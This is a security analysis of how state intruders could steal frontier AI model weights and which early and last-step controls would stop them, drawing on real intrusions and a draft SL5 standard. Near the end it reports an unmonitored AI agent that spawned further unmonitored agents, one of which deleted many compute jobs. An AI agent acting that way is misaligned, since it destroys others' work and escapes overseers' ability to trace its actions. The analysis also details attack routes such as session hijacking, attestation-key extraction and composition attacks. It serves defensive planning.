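In the hypothetical theft described at the start, the officers take over the login session of the engineer who maintains the inference servers. After the engineer logs in, the server issues a token, which the engineer's computer sends with each request so that the engineer doesn't have to log in again. The server treats anyone who presents the token as the engineer.

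The officers can copy the token to their own computer, or leave it where it is and work through the engineer's laptop. NSA's 2021 guidance draws a similar distinction. In its first example, an intruder uses stolen credentials on an unknown device, and the system refuses access because the device fails its check. In another, the intruder has taken over the user's device and can authenticate as both the user and the device.

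| Control | Stage | Session copied to the officers' computer | Officers working through the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login with a physical security key | Early | Detects nothing, because the engineer logged in earlier | Detects nothing, for the same reason |
| Device check | Early | Finds an unknown computer and refuses access | Finds the engineer's registered laptop, fully updated |
| Behaviour monitoring | Early or middle | May flag an unfamiliar address | Finds little if the officers keep to the engineer's hours and habits |
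| Permission check on the stored weights | Last step | Refuses, if the engineer's job doesn't include reading them | Same |
| Approval by a second person | Last step | Brings the request to a colleague's attention | Same |
| Limit on outbound data | Last step | Blocks or slows a transfer of terabytes | Same |

The early controls depend on telling the officers apart from the engineer, which becomes very hard once the officers are on the engineer's laptop. The last-step controls don't depend on that distinction because they restrict an action for the officers and the engineer alike.

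A last-step control that checks only whether the account has permission protects the weights no better than a login does. Rose and colleagues concede that an intruder with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach, such as the staff database if the intruder is using a human resources employee's account and computer. If an engineer is allowed to copy the weights alone, an intruder using the engineer's account can copy them too. The protection comes from a rule that nobody may copy the weights alone, which honest staff have to put up with every day.

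An engineer who maintains inference servers can usually install software on them, so the officers could submit a small update that reads the weights from a server's memory. This would avoid the permission check on the stored file. The developer therefore has to control changes to the server software as strictly as access to the file. A second engineer reviewing the update would see plausible work under a familiar colleague's name. NSA warns that administrators and defenders may tire of denying everything by default and always assuming a breach, and a tired reviewer is likely to approve the update.

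Early defences had a better chance when the engineer opened the infected document, before the session was stolen. After that, asking for the security key again before any sensitive action would help in both versions, because the officers would have to wait for the engineer to touch the key or trick the engineer into doing so. This applies strong authentication, an early control, at the last step.

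### Early controls within zero trust

The security key and the device check that defeats the copied session both come from zero trust guidance. CISA's maturity model has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Under the identity pillar, agencies move from passwords to phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, and under the devices pillar, they verify a machine's condition before granting access. NSA recommends strong authentication partly because it makes credentials harder to steal "in the first place", which amounts to early disruption.

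NSA's 2026 primer covers 91 activities an organisation should complete to reach the American military's target level of zero trust. By a count of its headings, 27 concern users and devices, and 17 concern data. The user and device activities include multifactor authentication, patching, antivirus software and tools for detecting intruders on individual machines. The data activities include monitoring who opens files and preventing sensitive data from leaving. The list also includes a threat intelligence programme, the kind of work that Lockheed Martin's analysts did with their three emails. The count doesn't show what each activity costs, but an organisation couldn't complete the list by working only on the last steps of an intrusion.

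Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones, each with its own access rules. It obstructs lateral movement more directly than any other part of zero trust. But CISA writes that it "does not replace defense-in-depth", meaning several layers of protection, and tells organisations to keep managing their software flaws.

An AI developer's announcement that it has adopted zero trust therefore doesn't show whether it spends more on early or late defences. A breach at such an organisation is just as hard to interpret. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust deadline* (Bernstein, 2026) reports a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, and cites experts who call zero trust a "moving target". To use that breach as evidence for either school, one would need to know which controls the Air Force had in place and which of them the intruders got past.

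## How long state intruders stay undetected

The case for assuming a breach depends partly on the possibility that a developer may not notice an intruder. The usual evidence is dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and detection. But dwell time alone doesn't show whether a defender was quick enough, because that also depends on when the theft took place.

Suppose the officers in the hypothetical theft get onto the engineer's laptop on 1 March and spend six weeks finding the weights and a way to read them. On 12 April they begin copying two terabytes at one megabyte a second, and they finish on 5 May. The developer discovers them on 1 July. The dwell time is 122 days, but the time to objective, from entry to completed theft, is 65 days, so the developer is 57 days late. If the officers had needed until August to reach the weights, the developer would have caught them in time with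 the same dwell time.

Criminals often split the work between one group that breaks in and another that uses the access. The hand-off time is the time between the first group's entry and the second group gaining access. It can be extremely short, and the hand-off usually happens before anyone has stolen anything.

### Mandiant's figures for 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days each for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant thinks the overall median rose because it handled so many cases of these two kinds, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that defenders became slower.

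The 122-day figure is more relevant to an AI developer worried about state intruders, because the 14-day figure includes ransomware attacks, in which the attackers eventually announce themselves to get paid. In Mandiant's investigations, attackers told 14% of all victims and 44% of ransomware victims about the breach.

Across all the investigations, 52% of victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024, and 34% heard from an outside body. A state that has copied a model won't send a ransom note, so the closer comparison is with victims who didn't learn of the intrusion from the attackers. Of those, about 60% found it themselves and 40% heard from an outside body. Outsiders may also be less likely to notice a stolen model, because a state can run it in private, whereas criminals often offer stolen customer records for sale.

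The median time for one criminal group to hand access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group typically gets in with a malicious advertisement or a fake browser update. It used to sell the access on an underground market, but now it often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The second group can then start work at any time, so the 22-second figure doesn't measure how fast anyone steals data.

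Hand-offs from one intruder to another matter for early disruption. A security team that treats malware on one laptop as a minor problem and waits a few hours to deal with it may find a much more capable group in the network. Mandiant advises removing the intruder while only one machine is affected, which it considers far more effective than trying to recover later. This advice is about criminals, however, and a state service that does its own break-ins doesn't need a hand-off.

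### Four state intrusions

Averages don't show what intruders did with their time. Four well-documented operations give a better idea, although the public record of each has gaps.

**BRICKSTORM** is a backdoor that suspected Chinese groups use to keep access to a network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at American law firms, software providers and other technology companies. The intruders had stayed for a mean of 393 days, which isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median because a few very long stays can raise a mean.

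The intruders put the backdoor on firewalls and similar network appliances, and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. Security teams usually can't install their monitoring software on these devices, and often leave them off the list of equipment to watch. In at least one case the intruders got in through a zero-day vulnerability. In many others the investigators couldn't tell how they had entered, because the intruders had stayed longer than the victim kept logs. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, less than a quarter of the average stay. Some victims found the backdoor by scanning their backups, and in several cases the intruders had already removed it from the live machine.

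The intruders read the email of developers and administrators and downloaded whole code repositories. In at least two cases they cloned the virtual machines of important systems, such as the domain controller, which holds the account details of everyone on the network. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruder clones a domain controller and deletes the clone 28 minutes later. The security software on the original machine did not help, because the intruders never switched the clone on and could read its files while it was off.

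CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's cyber agency, gives dates for one intrusion. On 11 April 2024, Chinese state intruders used a web server they already controlled to reach a domain controller and copy its database of accounts and passwords. The next day they reached a second domain controller, on the internal network, and copied its database too. This gave them the credentials of an outside IT provider, which they used to get into the server that managed the virtual machines. They also took cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities when they log in to other services. The Chinese group Storm-0558 used a similar key, stolen from Microsoft, to read American officials' email in 2023.

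These intruders kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after the first recorded activity. Their actual stay was longer, but investigators could not establish when or how they first compromised the web server. Detecting them a week after the first recorded activity would have been very quick by Mandiant's figures, but still too late to protect the passwords. The date they took the keys isn't public.

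**SolarWinds** is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was inside the company by September 2019, according to SolarWinds' timeline. It practised altering Orion while the software was being built, then inserted a backdoor that customers began to receive in a routine update in March 2020. Up to 18,000 organisations received the tampered software, and the SVR broke further into a much smaller number of them, including nine US federal agencies.

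The security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant and was itself a victim, discovered the operation in December 2020 after its staff questioned an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. By then the SVR had been active for about fifteen months at SolarWinds and up to nine months at its customers. The Justice Department later estimated that the intruders had access to some of its staff's email from about 7 May, seven months before the discovery. If they came in through the update, they reached the email within six weeks.

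**Salt Typhoon** is the name for Chinese state intruders who broke into telephone and internet companies. In August 2025, American and allied agencies dated the campaign to at least 2021 and reported that the intruders had successfully exploited publicly known flaws in routers and other network equipment. Cisco's researchers found that the intruders had mostly used stolen credentials at the victims Cisco examined, and had kept access to one victim for more than three years. The breaches of American carriers became public in the autumn of 2024. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency's staff had earlier spotted the same intruders on government networks, which helped investigators uncover the wider campaign. The intruders took call records in bulk, listened to a small number of people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. The dates when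 they first did these things aren't public.

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes intrusions by **Volt Typhoon**, another Chinese state group, at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group typically gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing router, firewall or other device. Government investigators working with private companies uncovered the campaign and disclosed it in May 2023. They later found signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

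The group rarely uses malware. It logs in with stolen administrator credentials, uses tools already on the machines, and may have avoided using some accounts outside working hours to avoid setting off an alert. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years, which would have kept its stolen logins valid as people changed their passwords. It did little else. The agencies are highly confident that the group is preparing to disrupt physical services during a crisis or conflict. In one case, it had reached a control system and could have moved to another.

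| Intrusion | Longest documented stay | Earliest known date for the objective |
|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM (CISA's case) | At least 510 days | Passwords on the first recorded day; keys undated |
| SolarWinds | About 15 months at the company, up to 9 at customers | Justice Department email within about 6 weeks of the tampered update |
| Salt Typhoon | More than 3 years | Not public |
| Volt Typhoon | At least 5 years | Sabotage not yet carried out when investigators found the group |

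### Whether a long stay helps the defender

These cases show that an intruder who has a foothold can often keep it for a long time. People who favour last-step controls can cite them as evidence that early detection fails, but the cases don't show how often defenders prevent a foothold, because an intrusion that fails at the first stage has no dwell time. Lockheed Martin's three blocked emails from 2009, for example, would not appear in Mandiant's median. If a developer stopped 99 attempts at the first stage and missed the hundredth for a year, its recorded dwell time would be one year.

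Some evidence suggests that early defences work where companies have concentrated them. Email phishing started 14% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024 but only 6% in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) links this drop to better automatic controls and reports that attackers have turned to phoning staff and help desks instead. Exploits remain the most common way in, at 32%. On average, attackers now begin to exploit a flaw an estimated seven days before its patch is released, so a company that installs every patch on the day it comes out will still be too late for many flaws.

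BRICKSTORM is a harder case for the kill chain argument, which relies on intruders reusing their tools. Yoder and colleagues never saw the group use the same control domain or malware sample at two victims, so a list of indicators like the one that caught the third email in 2009 would have caught nothing here. The group did repeat its behaviour. The appliances it compromised logged in to Windows computers, which appliances seldom need to do, and contacted internet addresses that didn't belong to their manufacturers. A defender can search for both signs, but they appear only after the intruder has a foothold.

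A long stay can also be seen as an opportunity for the defender. An intruder who spends months in a network has to log in, look around and move data, and the defender needs to notice only one of these actions. On this view, spending on hunting for intruders gives a developer many chances to save the weights after the first defences have failed.

That is true only if the theft comes late in the stay. It describes Volt Typhoon well, since investigators found the group before it had damaged anything, but it doesn't fit the Justice Department breach, where the intruders could read email for most of the time they were hidden. For Salt Typhoon, and for most of what the BRICKSTORM intruders took, nobody outside the investigations can tell whether the theft came late.

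Time to objective is rarely public, partly because victims have little reason to publish it and may not know it. The logs from the relevant week may be gone by the time they look. Mandiant has also seen capable intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it almost impossible to reconstruct when they took data.

#### How long a theft of weights might take

The officers in the hypothetical theft needed 65 days. At least half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's figures went on for 122 days or more, so the officers would probably have finished before the developer found them. The developer could improve its chances by detecting intruders sooner or by making the theft take longer. Last-step controls can slow the theft even when they don't stop it.

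This comparison treats detection and theft as separate events, but the theft itself can lead to detection. Two terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice than a few mailboxes, so an attempt to copy weights might shorten the dwell time. Many espionage victims lose far less data, and their dwell times may be a poor guide to how soon a transfer this large would be noticed. However, an intruder who already has the right credentials doesn't need six weeks to look around and could begin copying on the first day.

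An intruder may also arrive before the weights exist, while the model is still in training. That intruder has a reason to wait until training is finished, and would do best to imitate Volt Typhoon in the meantime by renewing credentials and doing little else. The developer then has months to find the intruder, but very little activity to detect. If the intruder stays hidden after the theft, the next model is at risk too. Catching a spy who reads email protects future messages even if it happens late, but catching an intruder after a finished model has been stolen protects only the models that come after it.

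Finding an intruder doesn't always end the intrusion. Yoder and colleagues recovered a copy of BRICKSTORM that the intruders had installed after the victim began its investigation and had programmed to stay silent until a date several months away. By then, the victim might have thought the network was clean. A developer that counts on catching intruders in time also has to be able to get them out, and a control on the weights themselves would keep working while the developer tried to remove them.

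### Why the averages mislead

Dwell time figures include only discovered intrusions. Suppose investigators have found 50 espionage intrusions with a median stay of 122 days, and another 25 are still running undetected, all of which have already lasted longer than any of the 50. The true median would be the 38th-shortest of the 75 stays, which is longer than 122 days. Nobody knows how many intrusions are missing from the figures, but some are. When Mandiant released a tool for finding BRICKSTORM, its chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told reporters that many organisations would use it and discover current or past intrusions, according to CyberScoop.

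Even for discovered intrusions, the recorded length can be too short, because investigators count from the earliest evidence they have. In CISA's BRICKSTORM case, this was activity on a server that the intruders had already compromised. A victim that keeps its logs longer may report a longer dwell time than one that deletes them, even though the victim with the longer logs has better security.

Mandiant's sample of victims biases the median in the other direction, upward, because it consists of companies that ask Mandiant for help. A company that notices an intruder within an hour and removes the malware itself doesn't need to hire investigators, so its success doesn't lower the median. The same is probably true of many large technology companies with their own response teams, and the leading AI developers are more like those companies than like a law firm or a water utility.

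An AI developer can also afford more monitoring than the typical victim, and can concentrate it on the servers that hold the weights. But it is a more attractive target, and a state running an OC5 operation against it would presumably take more care than the average spy Mandiant investigates. Its network is growing quickly, which makes intruders harder to spot. Like other organizations, it also uses firewalls and virtual machines, the kind of equipment where BRICKSTORM hides.

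These differences don't all point the same way, and there are no published dwell times for AI developers that would show their net effect. The 122 days are still useful as a rough warning. A developer whose plan works only if it finds a state intruder within a week would need to detect intruders far faster than at least half of Mandiant's espionage victims did.

### A contractor's key at Anthropic

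The closest public case at an AI developer came in April 2026, though it involved neither a state nor stolen weights. Anthropic described it in its risk report that August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw and obtained an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. Access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included the restricted model Mythos Preview, and the filters that block help with biological weapons weren't running.

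Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the same times and locates the flaw in a data-collection platform outside the system that serves ordinary customers. Anthropic reported that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or broken into its core network. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) adds that Anthropic reviewed the logs of the contractors' use of the models and judged the risk low.

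News stories from April probably concern the same incident. On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said on 22 April that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside vendors, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The month, model and contractor match, but the news stories mention a guessed location and no API key, so the identification isn't certain.

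Anthropic took several weeks to discover the incident and then 90 minutes to respond. In the state cases, too, the long delay came before detection. The locations were also similar. The BRICKSTORM groups hid on appliances that security teams seldom watch, and the contractors used a data-labelling platform. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", though it wrote this about a different failure on those platforms.

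The contractors' time to objective was close to zero because they wanted to use the models and the key let them do so at once. Even a security team that noticed them after a day would have been late. Similarly, an intruder who steals an account with permission to copy the weights would be slowed only by the speed of the transfer.

The incident is weak evidence about last-step controls because the contractors didn't test Anthropic's controls on the weights, which may be very good. Their key let them put questions to a model, which is different from reading the file that contains it, and there is no sign that they tried to go further.

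A second episode in Anthropic's report is more relevant here because it happened in a computing cluster that held highly sensitive material. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task there, and Anthropic wasn't monitoring this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The gap was in the monitoring of AI agents, and Anthropic may well watch human logins to the cluster more closely. If it doesn't, an intruder could copy files there for some time unnoticed, because copying doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

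## Controlling access to weights and decryption keys

An intruder who copies an encrypted file of weights can't run the model without the key. Ciphers for stored data are usually symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. A developer with two terabytes of encrypted weights can therefore concentrate on protecting the 32-byte key.

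Unlike the weights, the decryption key fits in a small device built to guard it, but its size also makes it much easier to carry off. A dishonest employee who saw the key could write it on a slip of paper, and no limit on outbound data would stop that. An intruder who already had the encrypted file could then use the copied key to decrypt the model.

### Loading a model onto a server

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what a developer would need to reach SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. Its design, combined with ordinary key management, gives five steps for loading a model onto a new inference server. The server consists of accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, and a host, the ordinary computer they plug into.

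1. **Storage.** The disk holds only encrypted weights.
2. **Key store.** The key stays in a separate hardware device, built so that the key never leaves it in readable form.
3. **Approval.** Two people have to agree before the device releases the key to the server.
4. **Attestation.** Each accelerator proves what software it is running. As it starts up, it calculates hashes of that software and signs them with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
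5. **Decryption.** The key store encrypts the weights' key so that only the approved accelerators can read it. They block the host from their memory, decrypt the weights inside, and encrypt any sensitive data before the host can touch it.

| Step | Intruder with a stolen disk | With an administrator's credentials | With full control of the host | With physical access to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
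| Storage | Gets an unreadable file | Gets the same file | Gets the same file | Gets the same file |
| Key store | Gains nothing | Can ask to use the key but can't copy it | Can pass on requests but can't read the key | Gains nothing, because the device is elsewhere |
| Approval | Gains nothing | Has one of the two approvals at most | Can wait for a load that staff approve | Can wait for the same load |
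| Attestation | Gains nothing | Can propose altered software for approval | Fails the check if the software is altered | May extract the signing key and fake the proof |
| Decryption | Gains nothing | Can put questions to the model, if the account allows it | Sees encrypted data but can choose which approved operations run | May read weights inside a chip |

Without the last two steps, the host would decrypt the weights in its own memory, and anyone who controlled the host could read them.

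The difference between using a key and copying it matters most after the developer discovers the intruder. Closing the account cuts off an intruder who could only send requests to the key store, but one who copied the key can still decrypt the stolen file. Replacing the key doesn't prevent this, because the old key still opens that file.

#### Two approvals

Requiring two people to approve a release makes bribery much harder. Suppose twelve employees can give approval, and each has an independent 3% chance of secretly working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is 31%, but the chance that at least two do is only 5%. Thiergart and colleagues want one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also suggest enforcing the rule mathematically, by splitting the key. In the simplest version, one person holds a random number as long as the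 key, and the other holds the result of combining that number with the key. Neither half alone contains any information about the key.

The calculation assumes that the two approvers fail independently. That is reasonable for bribery but less so for hacking, because an intruder who can take over one engineer's laptop can often take over another the same way. Requiring two approvals from ordinary laptops may therefore add little protection over requiring one. Separate devices used only to approve requests would be harder to compromise together.

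A large public service also restarts servers too often for two people to approve every load. The developer could instead have them approve each version of the server software once, and let the key store automatically release the key to any machine that proves it is running that version. Security would then depend mostly on the software review. If a tired reviewer approves the officers' memory-reading update from the hypothetical theft, the accelerators will correctly attest that they are running approved software, and the key store will send them the key.

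### Weights in use

Encryption cannot protect the weights all the time, because an accelerator has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, avoids this in principle but has been far too slow for large language models. A backup copy can stay encrypted for months, but a server that answers users around the clock always holds decrypted weights in memory, where disk encryption does not protect them.

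Confidential computing tries to protect data while it is being processed. The hardware sets aside an area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system can't read. *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's projects, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Neither was in its top six for cost-effectiveness.

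Current chips provide only part of what the SL5 draft requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the features that isolate memory and verify code on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted execution environment in the host's processor. The draft requires the accelerator to control both features itself, so that a compromised host cannot interfere. Manufacturers have to design such features into the silicon, which takes years, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

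#### Physical attacks

Makers of commercial chips generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they observed the traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. They could then make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and showed that this also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. Another team had used a device costing about $50 to break Intel and AMD protections on an older type of memory.

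A stolen attestation key could expose more of a model's weights than a chip that leaks its memory. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, a two-terabyte model occupies at least ten of them, and an intruder who reads the memory of one gets at most a tenth of the model. An intruder who can fake an attestation may receive the decryption key for the whole model. The intruder would still need a connection to the key store, and a developer can refuse keys to any chip that isn't in its inventory. These attacks also require physical access to the server, so they are a greater worry in a rented data centre than in one where the developer employs the guards.

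The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection wherever weights exist unencrypted, including in the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering. The draft extends this protection to the factory, because someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other control.

#### Approved operations in a harmful order

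A host that can't read the accelerator's memory still controls which operations the accelerator runs. Suppose the approved operations include one that copies data from one part of memory to another and one that sends the contents of the results area to the user. Both are necessary, and each is harmless on its own, but a compromised host could have the accelerator copy some weights into the results area and then send them out. Every operation would carry a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

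They consider two remedies promising. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify that none of these can leak data, alone or in combination. Developers could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it would make their software more complicated.

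Nobody has yet shown that either remedy suits all the work a developer does with weights. An approved list seems feasible for ordinary inference, which repeats much the same sequence for each piece of text. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is harder to accommodate because researchers need to read internal values that other users never see, and they often don't know in advance which ones they will want.

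### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

The draft deals with these weaknesses partly by keeping intruders away from the chips. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, which worked with government specialists and security engineers from AI companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, mainly covers the measures that take years to prepare. It describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

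Everything runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Only machines in the network's weight enclaves have direct access to the weights. Training, inference and interpretability research all take place in these enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network connection to any other enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.

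Only code that has passed tests and carries the developer's signature can run inside. This would have stopped the officers from simply installing a program on a server they controlled. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run on the rest of the air-gapped network, where the rules are looser. AI models can write and run their own experiments there in confined environments.

The physical rules resemble those for rooms that hold classified US government information. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks in an enclave need shielding that cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion, because a nearby receiver might otherwise reconstruct data from them.

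An air gap would be impossible for a public chatbot. The draft is written mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, so its best model earns more from internal work than from customers. Such a developer could keep that model in an enclave and sell access to a weaker one. If it also sold access to the best model, this design would not protect the copies on its public servers, and a state could try to steal those instead.

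An air gap also does not keep out employees recruited by a state. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting, but they doubt that a private company can investigate people thoroughly enough to exclude those working for a determined state. They leave open whether the government would have to help.

### One stolen signing key

Several of these controls accept anything that carries the right signature, so an intruder who has the signing key can get past them. In 2023, an intruder with a Microsoft signing key broke into Exchange Online. The account below comes from a US government inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

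Microsoft's identity system signs the tokens it issues at login, and its mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. The Chinese group Storm-0558 obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw caused the mail servers of businesses and governments to accept it too. This gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

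In May and June 2023 the group read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, at 22 organisations. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It did not need to steal a password or infect a laptop at any of these organisations, so their early defences could not have stopped it.

The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of opened mailbox items. Only customers who paid for a premium service had access to this log. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. Similar alerts had been false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen credentials and did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June.

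This case is evidence against simply preferring last-step controls. The token check was the last step before the data, and it failed for every customer at once because it relied on a single secret. The log was also close to the data, but it recorded what people opened and didn't depend on the signing key. A developer could similarly log every use of the weights' decryption key in a system that the key's administrators can't alter.

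Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this because of technical difficulties. If it had retired the key on time, the stolen copy would probably have been useless by 2023. It is harder to say whether better storage would have prevented the theft, because Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how or when the group had got the key when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024. The board nevertheless judged the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

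Someone who stole the key that signs an AI developer's server software could get the accelerators to run a program that leaks the weights. Giving each site its own signing key would limit the damage to one site. Someone who stole an attestation key could impersonate an accelerator.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

One of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses was that the intruders could break the cryptography itself, perhaps with a quantum computer. That was a remote possibility in 2023. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office had announced that American companies had made such discoveries, and that these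 posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The companies did not name the affected algorithms or say how much computing power an attack would need, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of over several years as they had planned.

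Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use to agree on keys and sign data, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, but that RSA, an older method, might be safe for now. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, warns against reading too much into the NSA's list of approved algorithms, because the agency usually recommends only one of each type and leaves out others that may be sound. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the guidance tells operators to remove certain algorithms but doesn't describe any of them as broken. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the people who know the details can't discuss them.

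#### Reading a stolen copy later

The NSA also warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Whether this threatens a stolen file of weights depends on what else the intruder collected. The file itself is encrypted with a symmetric cipher, but the passage that Garrett quotes from the NSA's guidance concerns the algorithms for establishing keys, signatures and certificates, which belong to a different branch, public-key cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an earlier attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on AES, the most common symmetric cipher. The attack worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, and affected no system in use.

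An intruder who has only the encrypted file therefore probably can't read it, although the companies haven't ruled out the possibility. But an intruder who also recorded the message in which the key store sent the key to a server could eventually extract the 32-byte key and open the file, if one of the weakened algorithms protected that message. Moving to new algorithms in 2027 would protect later messages but not the recorded one.

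The developer's loss depends on how long the stolen copy stays unreadable. A frontier model loses much of its commercial value once better ones replace it, whereas a diplomatic cable may stay sensitive for decades. A copy that becomes readable in 2035 would be a modest commercial loss, but one that becomes readable in the summer of 2027 would be nearly as bad as an ordinary theft.

Weak signatures are a separate danger, because an attacker who could forge them would not need to steal a key to do what Storm-0558 did. Replacing the algorithm ends this threat once no system accepts the old signatures. But replacement may be slow for accelerators, because the SL5 draft has them check firmware against keys that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. If a chip can check only a weakened type of signature, the developer may have to buy new chips.

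The draft predates the disclosures, which affect its rules unevenly. It requires encrypted links between sites of the air-gapped network to use two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. This guards against a mistake by one supplier, but not against a weakness in an algorithm that both devices use. The draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all traffic that leaves an enclave's secure area, whereas government rules for secret facilities require them only for unencrypted traffic. The stricter rule looks wiser now, since an intruder has to tap the line before storing up messages.

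### The cost to research

Much research on models is trial and error, in which a researcher runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and changes a line. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so every change has to go through testing and signing. If that takes two hours, someone who used to try thirty variations a day can try only four, one after another. Researchers could recover some of the lost time by submitting several variations together, or by developing their code on a less sensitive model outside the enclave.

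The rest of the air-gapped network is also restricted. Anyone using it must work in a shielded, normally windowless room and can't bring in a phone or any other wireless device. Staff below the highest level of vetting need a constant escort there. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to vet most of them to that level or employ many escorts. Thiergart and colleagues say they want to preserve the speed of innovation, but they don't estimate how much their rules would reduce it.

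Training across several sites may suffer most. At each step of training, the machines calculate a correction for every weight and share it with one another. For a model with a trillion weights, an uncompressed set of corrections is as large as the model, so a cap on outgoing data high enough to let the corrections leave an enclave would let the weights leave too. The corrections would have to travel on disks. If a step takes 20 seconds, two sites that train together normally exchange corrections 4,320 times a day. Even if they worked separately for 500 steps at a time, they would need about nine exchanges a day, while the draft tentatively suggests one a day.

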